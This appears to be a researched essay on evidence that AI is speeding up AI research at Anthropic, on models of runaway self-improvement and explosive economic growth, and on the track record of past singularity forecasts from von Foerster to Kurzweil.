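She compares a tenfold gain to researchers living ten days for every day that passes for everyone else. This is a larger gain than having ten times as many staff, because people in large teams get in one another's way.

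The figure is close to what staff report. In informal Slack polls, users of Anthropic's best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express. That was twice what staff had reported for the Mythos 5 model a few months earlier. But METR considered these answers very weak evidence, because people put little effort into them and one person's gain is different from a gain for the whole company.

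Cotra's tenfold figure is also very sensitive to the size of the acceleration. Suppose algorithms used to account for half of overall progress. For overall progress to be 1.9 times as fast, algorithms must improve 2.8 times as fast and researchers must produce about eight times as much, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. If another of METR's estimates, 1.4-fold, is right, algorithms must improve only 1.8 times as fast and researchers must produce about three times as much. The agreement between Cotra's calculation and the Slack polls is therefore less impressive than it looks, because using the 1.4-fold estimate would have put them far apart.

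### Earlier estimates, from Anthropic and from sceptics

Before METR's assessment, most public evidence suggested a smaller speed-up. Anthropic said in its August 2026 risk report that AI was making its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the research was going twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Mowshowitz recalls that the September technical card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5-fold or more. Anthropic said its AI was leading 26 percent of its research and development, but that figure measures how much supervision the work needs and can't be converted directly into a speed-up.

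By early November, Anthropic had told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. According to Cotra, that threshold is progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, with the increase plausibly due to AI. She thinks METR's findings show that Anthropic has already crossed it.

METR also thinks the earlier statements were too cautious. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. According to ETV Bharat, METR said the public version of the risk report understated the acceleration at the time. In May, METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic's February risk report for relying on a staff survey with too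 few respondents and insufficiently detailed questions.

In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, participants reported a median threefold gain in speed from AI but only a 1.4-fold to 2-fold gain in the value of their work. They may have overstated both, since surveys of this kind have been unreliable. An earlier METR study, which Todd cites, found that software engineers greatly overestimated how much AI helped them.

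Counting code avoids relying on self-reports but can also mislead. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that each engineer contributed about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argued that the increase still implies that AI coding agents more than doubled researchers' output. In a simple version of the reasoning, coding used to take a third of a researcher's time and output rises with the cube root of the amount of code, so eight times as much code doubles output. Kwa assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old. If AI writes three lines where a person would have written one, much of the gain disappears. Others at METR disagreed with his conclusion.

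Sceptics had good reasons at the time to expect less. In the spring, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain from Mythos Preview, an earlier model. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argued that AI was very unlikely to be as useful as having employees do everything four times as fast. Todd reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood put the gain in labour productivity at about 1.6-fold, which would make overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast. For both the 1.6-fold estimate and Cotra's tenfold estimate to be right, researchers' output would have to have risen about sixfold in roughly half a year. It is more likely that at least one of them is wrong.

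Todd also considered other explanations for Mythos Preview's high benchmark scores. The result might be a fluke, Anthropic might have been catching up with its rivals, or it might have used an unusual amount of training compute. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* added the possibility that Anthropic tunes its models to its internal benchmarks. METR's findings make the compute explanation much less likely for the whole year since October 2025, but they don't rule out the catching-up explanation, which would fit the lower figure for all developers.

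Ramez Naam used a Claude model to convert Mythos Preview's score to Epoch's public scale. According to Todd, outside estimates of this kind put Mythos Preview on the existing trend. In a September essay, *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*, Naam also interpreted OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat.

All these doubts came before METR published its data. Mowshowitz concedes that someone who looks only at released models could still see one jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. The unreleased models make that view harder to defend for Anthropic, but METR's assessment does not contradict OpenAI's flat results.

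### A runaway or a one-time gain

A year of doubled progress could have several explanations, including one in which the pace falls throughout the year. Suppose that cumulative research effort had been doubling every year, and that AI suddenly makes researchers three times as productive but never helps them more than that. Cumulative effort then quadruples in the first year. That is two doublings, so the company makes two years of its old progress in one, which is roughly what METR measured. But the pace starts at three times the old rate and drops to 1.5 times after one year and 1.2 times after two, because the work gets harder and the researchers get no additional help.

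A faster pace can last only if AI's contribution keeps growing. Let f be the share of research that AI has taken over, and suppose that the supply of human researchers and chips keeps growing at its old rate. In a simple model, each unit of progress in software then leads to fr further units, because it improves the AI that does part of the research. Those lead to (fr)² more, and so on. As long as fr is below 1, the series has a finite sum and the pace settles at

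1/(1 − fr)

times its old value. If fr reaches 1, the series has no finite sum, and progress runs away. This is the condition behind Yudkowsky's comparison with a nuclear chain reaction.

Cotra's upper range starts with algorithms improving 2.5 times as fast as before. If the pace has settled there, fr is 0.6, and what happens next depends on r:

| r | Share of research AI would be doing now | What happens as AI takes over the rest |
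|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 86 percent | Pace rises to about 3.3 times the old one and stays there |
| 1.2 | 50 percent | Runaway begins once the share passes 83 percent |

Eighty-six percent looks too high for a company whose AI can't yet make the most important contributions on its own. This mismatch would favour the higher value of r if the pace has settled, but nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether it has. The model also leaves out any shortage of computing power for experiments.

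Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discuss a fuller model of these feedbacks in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a July 2026 note on a site where METR publishes its researchers' work. The note is based on a paper on whether the feedbacks could be strong enough for acceleration to sustain itself. That paper appeared before METR's data, so it could not include them.

METR's result is therefore much better evidence that AI is speeding up research at one company than that the process will run away. It should still make a runaway seem more likely, because a runaway would be a long way off if AI had no effect on the company's pace of research. Several forecasters have moved their dates earlier because of the result. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. That conclusion depends heavily on the acceleration compounding,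 and one measured change of pace can't show whether it does.

The next few model generations should help show whether the speedup will continue. Anthropic's pace will fall back towards the old rate if the gain was a one-off, level off if the feedback is below the threshold, and keep rising if it is above. This may take a while to become clear, since the company trains only a few large models a year and the current estimate is already uncertain, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic's index also covers mainly tasks whose results are easy to check, and its benchmarks are increasingly saturated, which makes further progress harder to measure.

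Other measurements would separate the possibilities sooner:

- Anthropic's records of algorithmic efficiency and research effort, even in a summarised form, would give a direct estimate of r.
- A company could give some teams extra AI assistance but no extra chips. If their results hardly improved, experiments would be the limit.
- Randomly allowing or forbidding AI help on real research projects would measure its value better than a Slack poll.
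- A similar assessment at OpenAI or Google DeepMind would show whether the acceleration extends beyond one company that may have been catching up.

Some evidence is available without any company's permission. Cunningham and Nate Rush have examined public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms for signs that language models are speeding them up. Todd suggests watching the price of computing power, because companies would bid it up if AI systems that do research became much more valuable. The price has historically fallen by about 30 percent a year as chips improve, but it rose by about 30 percent in the four months before he wrote. Demand from ordinary customers could also raise it, so the price alone would not prove much.

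McCandlish said on 5 November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its pace in the coming weeks, including where it stands against the company's threshold. The trend within the past year would be the most useful information it could include for judging whether a runaway is likely, because an average of 1.9 is consistent with a pace that is rising, steady or already falling.

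## Whether faster AI would transform the whole world economy

Runaway progress in AI research would at first change only AI. Anthropic's researchers could work ten times as fast while farms, building sites and hospitals carried on at their usual pace. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones divide work into cognitive and physical tasks and suppose that an AI improves itself until its cognitive ability grows without limit. Because making things also requires physical tasks, output may still rise only modestly. Output could grow explosively if the AI also kept making physical work more productive, but the laws of physics may limit that.

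### How AI could make growth explosive

An economy can use its output to build more machines, but it can't quickly add more workers. Each machine added to a fixed number of workers helps less than the one before, since a farmer who can drive only one tractor gains little from a second. If AI and robots can do every job, this limit disappears, because the economy can then build more workers as well as more machines.

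Suppose first that machines do all the production and people still do the research. Output is then AK, where K is the stock of machines, including AI, and A is their productivity. If people invest a share s of output and technology improves at a rate g, then output, ignoring wear and tear, grows at the rate

g + sA

Suppose all production is automated, a dollar's worth of machines initially produces 30 cents of output a year, people invest a fifth of output, and technology improves by 2 percent a year. The economy grows by 8 percent a year at first, and the rate climbs as technology improves, but it takes nearly 80 years to reach 30 percent. In this example, automating all production doesn't bring explosive growth soon unless technology also improves faster.

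It would improve faster if AI did the research too, because output would then pay for more researchers. Aghion and colleagues show that in their equations income can then become infinite at a finite date, even if people still do some of the work. Let a be the share of production work that machines do, and b their share of research work. Under simple assumptions, the condition for an explosion becomes

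rb > 1 − a

Here r is the returns to research for the whole economy, which the figures of Bloom and his co-authors put at about a third. If machines did the same share of both kinds of work, the explosion would begin once that share passed three quarters. (One step of the published proof was wrong, as Jones notes in an annotated copy, but he also points to a correct proof.)

An r of a third would be far too low for a runaway in software alone, which needs an r above 1. The threshold is lower for the whole economy because output can also be invested in more machines and AI workers. In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) calculate that with an r of 0.32, growth explodes as long as doubling the machines and AI workers multiplies output by at least 1.6. That requirement is modest, since adding a second identical factory with its own staff should roughly double output.

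They also consider a world in which technology stops improving. Growth could still reach 30 percent if AI workers were cheap enough for the economy to add them very quickly. They estimate that computing power equal to a human brain costs $15,000 per worker, and find that an economy would need to save 20 percent of its output, an ordinary rate, to grow that fast.

This estimate looks optimistic. At the prices they use, a chip costs $60,000 to buy and power for three years and does the work of about 1.6 brains. That is about $37,500 per worker, which means a required saving rate of about 38 percent under their formula. Some estimates of the brain's computing power are ten times higher, which would make explosive growth unlikely at 2023 prices. Robots would add to the cost. But hardware prices were halving about every two and a half years, and better software might need less computing power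 than a brain does.

Models of this kind leave out how AI becomes good enough to replace workers. *GATE* (2025) describes a model from Epoch AI that includes this. It combines a model of how computing power and algorithms improve AI, a model of which tasks AI takes over, and a model of economic growth in which changing the level of investment is costly. An online version lets people vary the assumptions to see which ones matter, but people still have to decide which assumptions to use.

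### Work that AI can't speed up

The condition rb > 1 − a assumes that an economy can make up for scarce human work by using enough machine work, but often it can't. Suppose every product takes 100 hours of work, and AI learns to do 80 of those hours' work instantly and for free. If nothing can replace the other 20 hours, people can at best spend all their time on that remaining work and make five times as many products as before. Even faster AI would not increase output further.

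Even the fivefold rise requires people to change occupations. Accountants who lose their work would have to take up something AI can't do, perhaps nursing or plumbing. If everyone stayed in the same occupation, output would not rise at all, because the 20 hours would limit it as much as before.

Few products have such a rigid recipe. A hospital with too few nurses can use more monitoring equipment, and a family that finds restaurants expensive can buy better ready-made food. If f is the share of work that AI can't do and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, with σ below 1, Erdil and Besiroglu show that output can rise by a factor of at most

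(1/f)^(1/(1 − σ))

This formula assumes that AI supplies unlimited amounts of the work it can do and that people move to the rest:

| Share of work AI can't do | No substitution | σ = 1/3 | σ = 1/2 | σ = 2/3 | σ = 1 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 4-fold | 8-fold | 16-fold | 64-fold | no limit |
| 20% | 5-fold | 11-fold | 25-fold | 125-fold | no limit |
| 10% | 10-fold | 32-fold | 100-fold | 1,000-fold | no limit |
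| 5% | 20-fold | 89-fold | 400-fold | 8,000-fold | no limit |

Bottlenecks are therefore a much stronger argument against infinite growth than against a transformed world. Whether growth counts as explosive depends as much on how quickly AI takes over work as on how much it leaves to people. A fivefold rise in output would take only about six years at 30 percent a year, but spread over 40 years it amounts to about 4 percent a year, hardly more than the world's current growth rate.

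Erdil and Besiroglu think elasticities between 0.45 and 0.87 are plausible, and guess that people would insist on human providers for 5 to 10 percent of current work. Those figures allow enormous gains. But the elasticities come from studies of how machines have replaced labour in the American economy, and may not apply to an economy in which AI does nearly everything. The gains also depend on unlimited AI work, which is a strong assumption. If AI only increased the input available for each task tenfold, output could rise at most tenfold, even with full automation.

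Automating the last tasks raises output the most. With an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 1/2, automating half of all tasks quadruples output, and automating half of what remains quadruples it again. If AI took over the same number of tasks every year, growth would start slowly and become extremely fast as the last tasks were automated.

The result is very different if the remaining tasks keep getting harder to automate. Aghion and colleagues suppose that each year machines take over the same fraction of the tasks people still do. With an elasticity of 1/2 and a fraction of 1 percent, output grows by about 2 percent a year, much as American incomes have for 150 years. In a simulation with that growth rate, machines eventually do almost everything, yet about two thirds of income still goes to workers, because the little work they do is scarce and essential. An AI that could learn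 any job a person can do would presumably automate the remaining tasks quickly, but a series of specialised systems that each took years to develop might reproduce the steady growth of the past.

Past technology gives some support to the cautious view. Aghion and colleagues note that computers have become roughly a hundred billion times faster since the Second World War, while power plants have become only modestly more efficient, and economic growth has not accelerated. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, thinks that automating intelligence may have broader effects than electricity or semiconductors did. He considers faster growth distinctly possible, but expects "weak links" to slow the acceleration. He observes that people have 100 million times more transistors on their desks than in the 1970s, but are not 100 million times more productive. This comparison is weaker evidence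 about AI that, unlike transistors, could work on the weak links themselves.

### Energy, factories and rules

Erdil and Besiroglu examine several physical limits on growth and find that the economy is far from reaching them. They calculate that the sunlight reaching the Earth carries about a thousand times the energy people use, though they give the figure as ten thousand times elsewhere in the paper. Towns and cities cover 1.5 million of the roughly 100 million square kilometres of habitable land. Output might therefore rise roughly a hundredfold before land ran short, even if nobody learned to use it more efficiently. At 30 percent growth a year, a hundredfold rise would take about 18 years.

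The speed of construction is a tighter limit. China sustained growth of around 10 percent a year while catching up with richer countries, and reached about 15 percent in its best years. Erdil and Besiroglu think that with AI's help the world could double that best rate, to 30 percent. But China could copy technology and import equipment from more advanced economies, and the world as a whole has no such economies to draw on. An economy growing 30 percent a year almost quadruples in five years, and a power plant that takes five years to build would produce no electricity during that time.

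Governments could slow AI's effect on the economy by restricting large training runs, requiring human supervision in courts and hospitals, or limiting the data that companies may use. Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that this would prevent explosive growth, since any country that didn't impose such limits would gain so much. They cite England's attempt to keep its industrial technology at home by banning skilled workers from emigrating and manufacturers from exporting machinery. Smugglers got around the bans for decades, and by the 1840s the government had repealed them.

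This precedent shows how hard it is to stop a technology from spreading abroad, but it is weaker evidence about whether a country can slow one at home. Rules might also prevent explosive growth by slowing AI's effect on the economy rather than stopping it, for example by stretching a fivefold rise in output from six years to forty.

Some delays could happen without government action. If AI systems are unreliable or hard to control, businesses will want people to supervise them, and that supervision becomes part of the work AI can't do. A company may also stop development for its own reasons, as OpenAI's pause in training shows. Aghion and colleagues add that very fast innovation could undermine itself. If a competitor's AI makes every invention obsolete almost at once, a company can't earn back what it spends on human researchers and may stop employing them.

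Erdil and Besiroglu consider nine objections and judge five unlikely to prevent explosive growth and four very unlikely to. The chance that at least one of the nine prevents it could still be large. As a hypothetical illustration, if each of the first five had a 10 percent chance of preventing it, each of the other four had a 3 percent chance, and these chances were independent, the chance that none would prevent it would be only 52 percent. Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that explosive growth is about as likely as not this century if AI can do nearly all work. They also argue that the objections are not independent, because very capable AI would help with all of them.

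In their introduction, Erdil and Besiroglu give similar odds that widespread automation and explosive growth will both happen. That is a stronger claim than the one in their conclusion, which assumes the automation and is therefore safer to quote. They report that Davidson tentatively gave explosive growth a 30 percent chance under a similar assumption. Neither Davidson's estimate nor the one in their conclusion is the probability of a transformed economy, because both leave out the chance that such AI never arrives.

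### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), the economist William Nordhaus looks for signs that a singularity is already on its way. He argues that the outcome depends on whether information can easily replace the other things an economy uses, such as labour, energy and materials. If it can, growth accelerates, perhaps without limit; otherwise, further improvements in computers eventually stop mattering.

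He first looked at consumers, using American data on 89 kinds of spending from 1929 to 2012. Categories whose prices fell tended to take a smaller share of spending. If their share tended to grow instead, the fastest-improving industries would come to dominate the economy and raise growth.

Six further tests concern production. A forum discussion, *Are we approaching the singularity?*, summarises them:

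| Expected as a singularity approaches | What Nordhaus found |
|---|---|
| Productivity grows faster and faster | Its growth was slowing |
| Wages grow faster and faster | Their growth was slowing |
| Capital becomes very cheap | Outside computing, its cost was falling fairly slowly |
| The stock of capital grows relative to output | It was slowly shrinking |
| Capital's share of income approaches 100 percent | It was rising by about 0.5 percent a year, so this would take roughly a century |
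| Information comes to dominate the capital stock | Its share was rising, but this would take over a century |

Nordhaus concluded in a 2015 paper that the singularity "is not near", and kept that conclusion when he revised the paper two years later. Both versions came before language models were useful for much. New data could change some of his results, particularly on information's share of capital, now that a few companies are spending the equivalent of more than 2 percent of American output on data centres and other investment.

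Nordhaus's tests look for an economy that is gradually approaching a singularity, so even with newer data they could miss an explosion that comes with little warning. In the simulation by Aghion and colleagues, capital earns only about a third of income while machines do nearly all the work, so an economy could be close to full automation and still fail the test of capital's share. If most of the growth comes from automating the last tasks, productivity would also show little sign of an explosion until late. Nordhaus's results are good evidence that no explosion was under way in the 2010s, but they don't rule out one that begins when AI passes some threshold of ability.

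### What economists and forecasters expect

In the best-known low estimate, the economist Daron Acemoglu calculated in 2024 that AI would add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth, or about 0.7 percent over a decade. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) explains that he considered most tasks open to AI either of low value or beyond what it could yet do reliably. In this kind of accounting, the gain is roughly the share of work AI affects times the saving on that work. For example, if AI cut costs by a fifth on 5 percent of all work, output would rise by about 1 percent.

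Other economists put larger numbers into similar calculations. Karger and colleagues cite estimates of 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year from one group, and 0.5 to 1.3 from Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel. Even 1.3 points a year would add only about 14 percent to output over ten years. None of these estimates is based on AI that can do everything people do. Anton Korinek assumes AI close to that level, and has modelled productivity growth above 18 percent a year. Much of the difference between Acemoglu's and Korinek's estimates therefore comes from their assumptions about how capable AI will become.

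Karger and colleagues tried to separate the two questions. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and think tanks, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. They asked for forecasts of US growth, first without any conditions and then assuming "rapid" AI progress. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030 and does them as cheaply and reliably as people do now. The economists gave this scenario a 14 percent chance.

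| Group | Growth around 2030, overall forecast | Growth around 2030, rapid AI progress | Growth in the late 2040s, overall forecast | Growth in the late 2040s, rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The figures are medians of yearly growth. Under rapid progress, the economists' typical range for the late 2040s was 1 to 7 percent, and the AI experts' was 2.3 to 9.3 percent. Some experts forecast growth well above 10 percent, but no group's median was close to 30 percent.

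These forecasts are hard to reconcile with the growth models. The economists' figures imply that rapid AI progress would make the US economy of 2050 about 25 percent larger than they otherwise expect. The rigid recipe would allow it to become five times larger, even with a fifth of the work left to people. So the economists must think that AI will spread slowly, that it will leave much more than a fifth of the work to people, or that displaced workers will stop working. They do expect some displaced workers to stop, since their median forecast is that the share of adults in the labour force will fall from about 62 percent to 55.

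They most often cited slow adoption, which is also Narayanan and Kapoor's main argument, and drew comparisons to electricity, cars and personal computers. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that others mentioned energy, chips and the time it takes to build data centres, and that several doubted a developed economy could sustain double-digit growth because none ever has. That last reason carries less weight here, because the historical record doesn't include any economy with machines that could do most human work.

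Karger and colleagues found that survey respondents disagreed about growth mainly because they disagreed about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and much less because they expected AI to improve at different speeds. So even if every economist in the survey accepted METR's measurements at Anthropic as evidence that rapid progress is coming, most of the dispute about growth could remain.

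Participants spent an average of eight hours on the survey, which is a serious strength. But the researchers invited 4,866 experts, and only two of the 69 economists came from the group they had recruited for being well known. All the questions were about the United States, so the answers are at best indirect evidence about the world.

### Early evidence from jobs and firms

If AI were replacing workers on a large scale, the effect should appear first in occupations where AI can do much of the job. In a 2025 study that Karger and colleagues review, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found that since generative AI became widespread, employment of American workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 13 percent in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to others. Wages in those occupations rose, which suggests that firms were keeping experienced staff and hiring fewer beginners.

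Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found a similar decline among young workers in Denmark, but it was not clearly linked to whether a firm had adopted generative AI. If AI were the cause, firms that use it should have cut back most. Other research found that the overall mix of occupations in the United States had hardly changed. The decline among young workers may be an early sign of a larger shift, but something else, such as falling demand in the industries that employ them, could explain at least part of it.

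Software developers were early adopters of AI. Anthropic's engineers now contribute far more code than they used to, but the company doesn't think their productivity has risen as much, as the bottleneck argument predicts. Somebody still has to decide what to build, check that it works and persuade customers to use it. If those steps don't speed up, writing more code will produce few additional products.

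Data on adoption and profits have similar limits. A firm counts as using AI whether it has automated a department or bought one subscription, and its profits may stay flat because competition has forced it to pass its savings on to customers. Such figures can show that AI is not yet transforming the economy, but they are little help in predicting what would happen if AI became able to do work it can't do now.

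If AI were transforming the whole economy, there should be clearer signs. Productivity would grow much faster than 2 percent a year for several years in a row. Companies would build power plants and factories faster than they ever have in rich countries, and the work AI still couldn't do would become expensive. If AI companies' revenues soared without these changes, the gains would probably be limited to a small part of the economy.

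Explosive growth could in principle go unmeasured, because statistical agencies are slow to count new products and miss much of the value of free ones. Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that these gaps would hide much growth. They cite an estimate that counting free online content would have raised US growth by only about 0.03 percentage points a year between 1995 and 2014.

### Which countries would benefit

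World output can grow explosively without most of the world taking part. If AI raised growth to 30 percent a year in countries that produce a quarter of world output, while the rest continued at 3 percent, world growth would rise to almost 10 percent in the first year and about 24 percent after ten. By then, the fast-growing countries would produce more than three quarters of world output. Output elsewhere would have risen by a third, the same as without AI.

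Measured global output would grow almost explosively in that world, but a farmer in one of the slower countries might notice very little. The industrial revolution also left most countries far behind for generations, though it eventually changed life nearly everywhere. A test of whether AI is globally transformative should therefore consider both the growth of world output and whether production and living conditions change in the countries where most people live.

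Software can spread quickly. Once a company has trained an AI system, it can run copies anywhere that has computers and electricity, without building a university or waiting for a new generation of doctors. People in poor countries could get medical advice or tutoring at little cost. They might also benefit from cheaper imports and better crops, even if the AI that designed them ran abroad.

But a boom driven by replacing workers should reach poor countries late, because labour there is cheap. An AI that costs $15,000 a year to run might be a bargain in California, but no employer would use it to replace someone who earns $2,000. If hardware prices kept halving every two and a half years, the AI would become cheaper than the worker after about seven years. Physical work, which makes up much of the work in poor countries, would take longer to automate because it needs robots.

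Aghion and colleagues suggest that unequal access to credit could keep poor countries from catching up with rich ones. Rich countries could afford machines that imitate any new technology almost immediately, leaving their own researchers free to invent more. Poor countries that couldn't borrow enough to buy the machines would need a growing share of their researchers just to keep up with foreign inventions. They expect this to widen the gap between countries. This conjecture has no data behind it, and it would be weaker if the best AI became cheap to rent.

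Karger and colleagues also describe work by Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, who fear that AI could stop poor countries from escaping poverty as many others did, by selling goods made with cheap labour to richer countries. If robots in rich countries could make the same goods for less, poor countries would lose the earnings they need to buy AI from abroad. Their consumers would still gain from lower prices, but only as long as these countries had something else to sell.

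Within rich countries, the gains could stay with a few firms. Aghion and colleagues point out that if AI can copy any invention as soon as it is published, inventors may keep their work secret instead of patenting it. AI companies may also keep their best research systems for their own use. Economists in the 2026 survey expected that, if AI progress is rapid, the richest tenth of American households would hold 80 percent of the country's wealth by 2050, up from about 71 percent in 2023.

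Governments could also keep the gains from spreading, by restricting chip exports or reserving the most capable systems for their own armed forces. Rules meant to slow AI at home would tend to spread the gains by moving investment to countries with fewer rules, if those countries had the power stations and factories to use it.

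## How past forecasts of a singularity have fared

People have been predicting dates for a singularity of one kind or another for more than sixty years, and some of those dates have passed. The accuracy of these predictions bears on how much a widespread expectation should count as evidence.

### The population singularity of 13 November 2026

In 1960 the journal *Science* published "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026", by Heinz von Foerster of the University of Illinois and his students Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot. They had collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and found that this curve fitted them:

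N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here N is the number of people and t is the year. On this hyperbola, population doubles each time the remaining time halves, and it reaches infinity in late 2026. Population estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7 percent. The date had a margin of error of five and a half years either way, so the exact day was a joke. Yakovenko (2025) points out in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* that it was von Foerster's birthday.

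The reasoning behind the curve was about human population, not machines, but it used the same kind of feedback as an intelligence explosion. Crowding slows the growth of most species because their members compete for food. People can communicate and cooperate, so von Foerster and his students supposed that a larger population would be better at overcoming hazards and would grow faster. They expected technology to keep everyone fed, and wrote that our great-great-grandchildren would be "squeezed to death" rather than starve.

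The table compares their curve with the years in which, according to Our World in Data's *Population Growth*, the population reached each round number:

| Year | Actual population | Population on the 1960 curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 4 billion | 3.6 billion |
| 1987 | 5 billion | 4.7 billion |
| 1998 | 6 billion | 6.5 billion |
| 2010 | 7 billion | 11 billion |
| 2022 | 8 billion | about 40 billion |

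For three decades the forecast looked good. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026) reports that it beat most demographers' projections throughout the 1970s and 1980s, although mathematicians and demographers had written to *Science* calling it "ridiculous" and "manifestly absurd". In 1987 Umpleby published an article in *Science* called "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule".

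Accounts differ on when the forecast failed. SciTechDaily says population fell behind the curve around 1993, whereas *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) says growth began to diverge from it within a few years of publication. Both can be right, because the population had a head start on the curve, which kept it ahead for another thirty years after growth began to diverge. On the curve, the growth rate climbs from 1.5 percent a year in 1960 to about 6 percent in 2010. The actual rate peaked at 2.3 percent in 1963 and was below 1 percent by 2020, according to Our World in Data's *Global population growth peaked six decades ago*.

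Growth slowed because people had fewer children. The birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level, roughly the cut von Foerster and his students recommended. Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026) describes economist Javier Birchenall's essay on their paper. Birchenall thinks their mathematics was sound but that they mistook the demography of their own time for a permanent feature of human life.

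Newer data also make the pattern look less permanent than it did in 1960. The paper claimed that Elizabeth I, with the evidence available to her, could have predicted the date to within 110 years. But Yakovenko finds that the fast hyperbola fits only from about 1700 to 2000. A slower curve fits the previous eleven thousand years and doesn't reach infinity until 3130. He attributes the change around 1700 to the industrial revolution and fossil fuels. Nobody could have predicted that change by extending the earlier curve.

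Yakovenko's own replacement forecast may also prove wrong. It has population peaking at 8.23 billion in 2030, while the United Nations projects a peak of about 10.3 billion in 2084. DeGeurin (2026), in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*, already puts the population at around 8.3 billion. That does not yet quite refute the forecast, because Yakovenko fitted his curve to World Bank figures, which run slightly lower.

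Von Foerster and his students meant that a centuries-old pattern of population growth was about to end, not that population would become infinite, and the pattern did end. Their forecast was therefore not foolish, but it is a good reason for caution about Roodman's fit to world output, which applies the same kind of rule. A feedback loop can stop working decades before the change is visible in the total. Falling birth rates would not slow the growth of an AI workforce, though something else might.

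### Good, Vinge and Kurzweil

The best-known forecasts of a machine singularity came from people who also helped define the idea. In 1965, Good thought it "more probable than not" that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. Nobody did, but he had claimed only a better than even chance, and a forecaster who gives predictions a 55 percent chance should be wrong nearly half the time.

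In 1993, Vinge predicted that people would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. He also wrote that he would be surprised if it was created before 2005 or after 2030. The thirty years ended in 2023 without superhuman intelligence, although someone could argue that the means existed because computers were fast enough and only the software was missing. The second prediction remains open until the end of 2030.

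Kurzweil expects AI to reach human level by 2029 and the singularity to come in 2045. He first gave the 2029 date in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), and he has kept to both dates while other people have changed theirs. In 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor $20,000, to go to charity, that a computer would pass a Turing test by 2029. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported in 2025 that judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73 percent of the time after five-minute conversations. The bet requires interviews lasting hours, so this result doesn't settle it, but the 2029 date looks more reasonable now than it would have to most specialists in 1999.

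| Forecast | Deadline | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Good: an ultraintelligent machine, more likely than not | 2000 | Did not happen |
| Vinge: the means to create superhuman intelligence | 2023 | Missed on most readings |
| Vinge: the singularity, between 2005 and 2030 | 2030 | Open |
| Kurzweil: human-level AI | 2029 | Open |
| Kurzweil: the singularity | 2045 | Open |

Kurzweil has also made well over a hundred smaller predictions that can be checked. In 2010 he reviewed 147 that he had made for 2009 and judged 86 percent correct or essentially correct. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, gave the 2009 predictions from the 1999 book to volunteers, who found only about half true or weakly true. One failed prediction was that people would create most of their text by speaking to a computer. When Armstrong repeated the exercise with the book's predictions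 for 2019, the volunteers found only about a quarter true or weakly true.

Getting half of specific predictions right ten years ahead is respectable, but getting a quarter right twenty years ahead is much less so. Many of the misses were simply too early. Kurzweil wrote that by 2019 people would be starting to have relationships with automated personalities, as companions and teachers. Volunteers who scored this prediction in 2020 had good reason to reject it, but such relationships were common a few years later. If his larger forecasts are early by a similar margin, human-level AI would arrive in the 2030s. He would lose the bet, but the delay would make very little difference to anyone else.

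### Always twenty years away

Three famous people are a small sample, and people remember them partly because their forecasts were striking. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third of those dates were 15 to 25 years after the prediction. Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

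Armstrong and Sotala found no clear difference between the dates that experts and non-experts predicted for human-level AI. They also could not distinguish the predictions still open in 2012 from those that had already failed. They thought this was to be expected, because people develop good judgement on problems where they get quick and frequent feedback, and nobody had ever seen human-level AI arrive. An AI researcher in 1970 knew a great deal about programs but had little practice predicting when an event decades away would happen.

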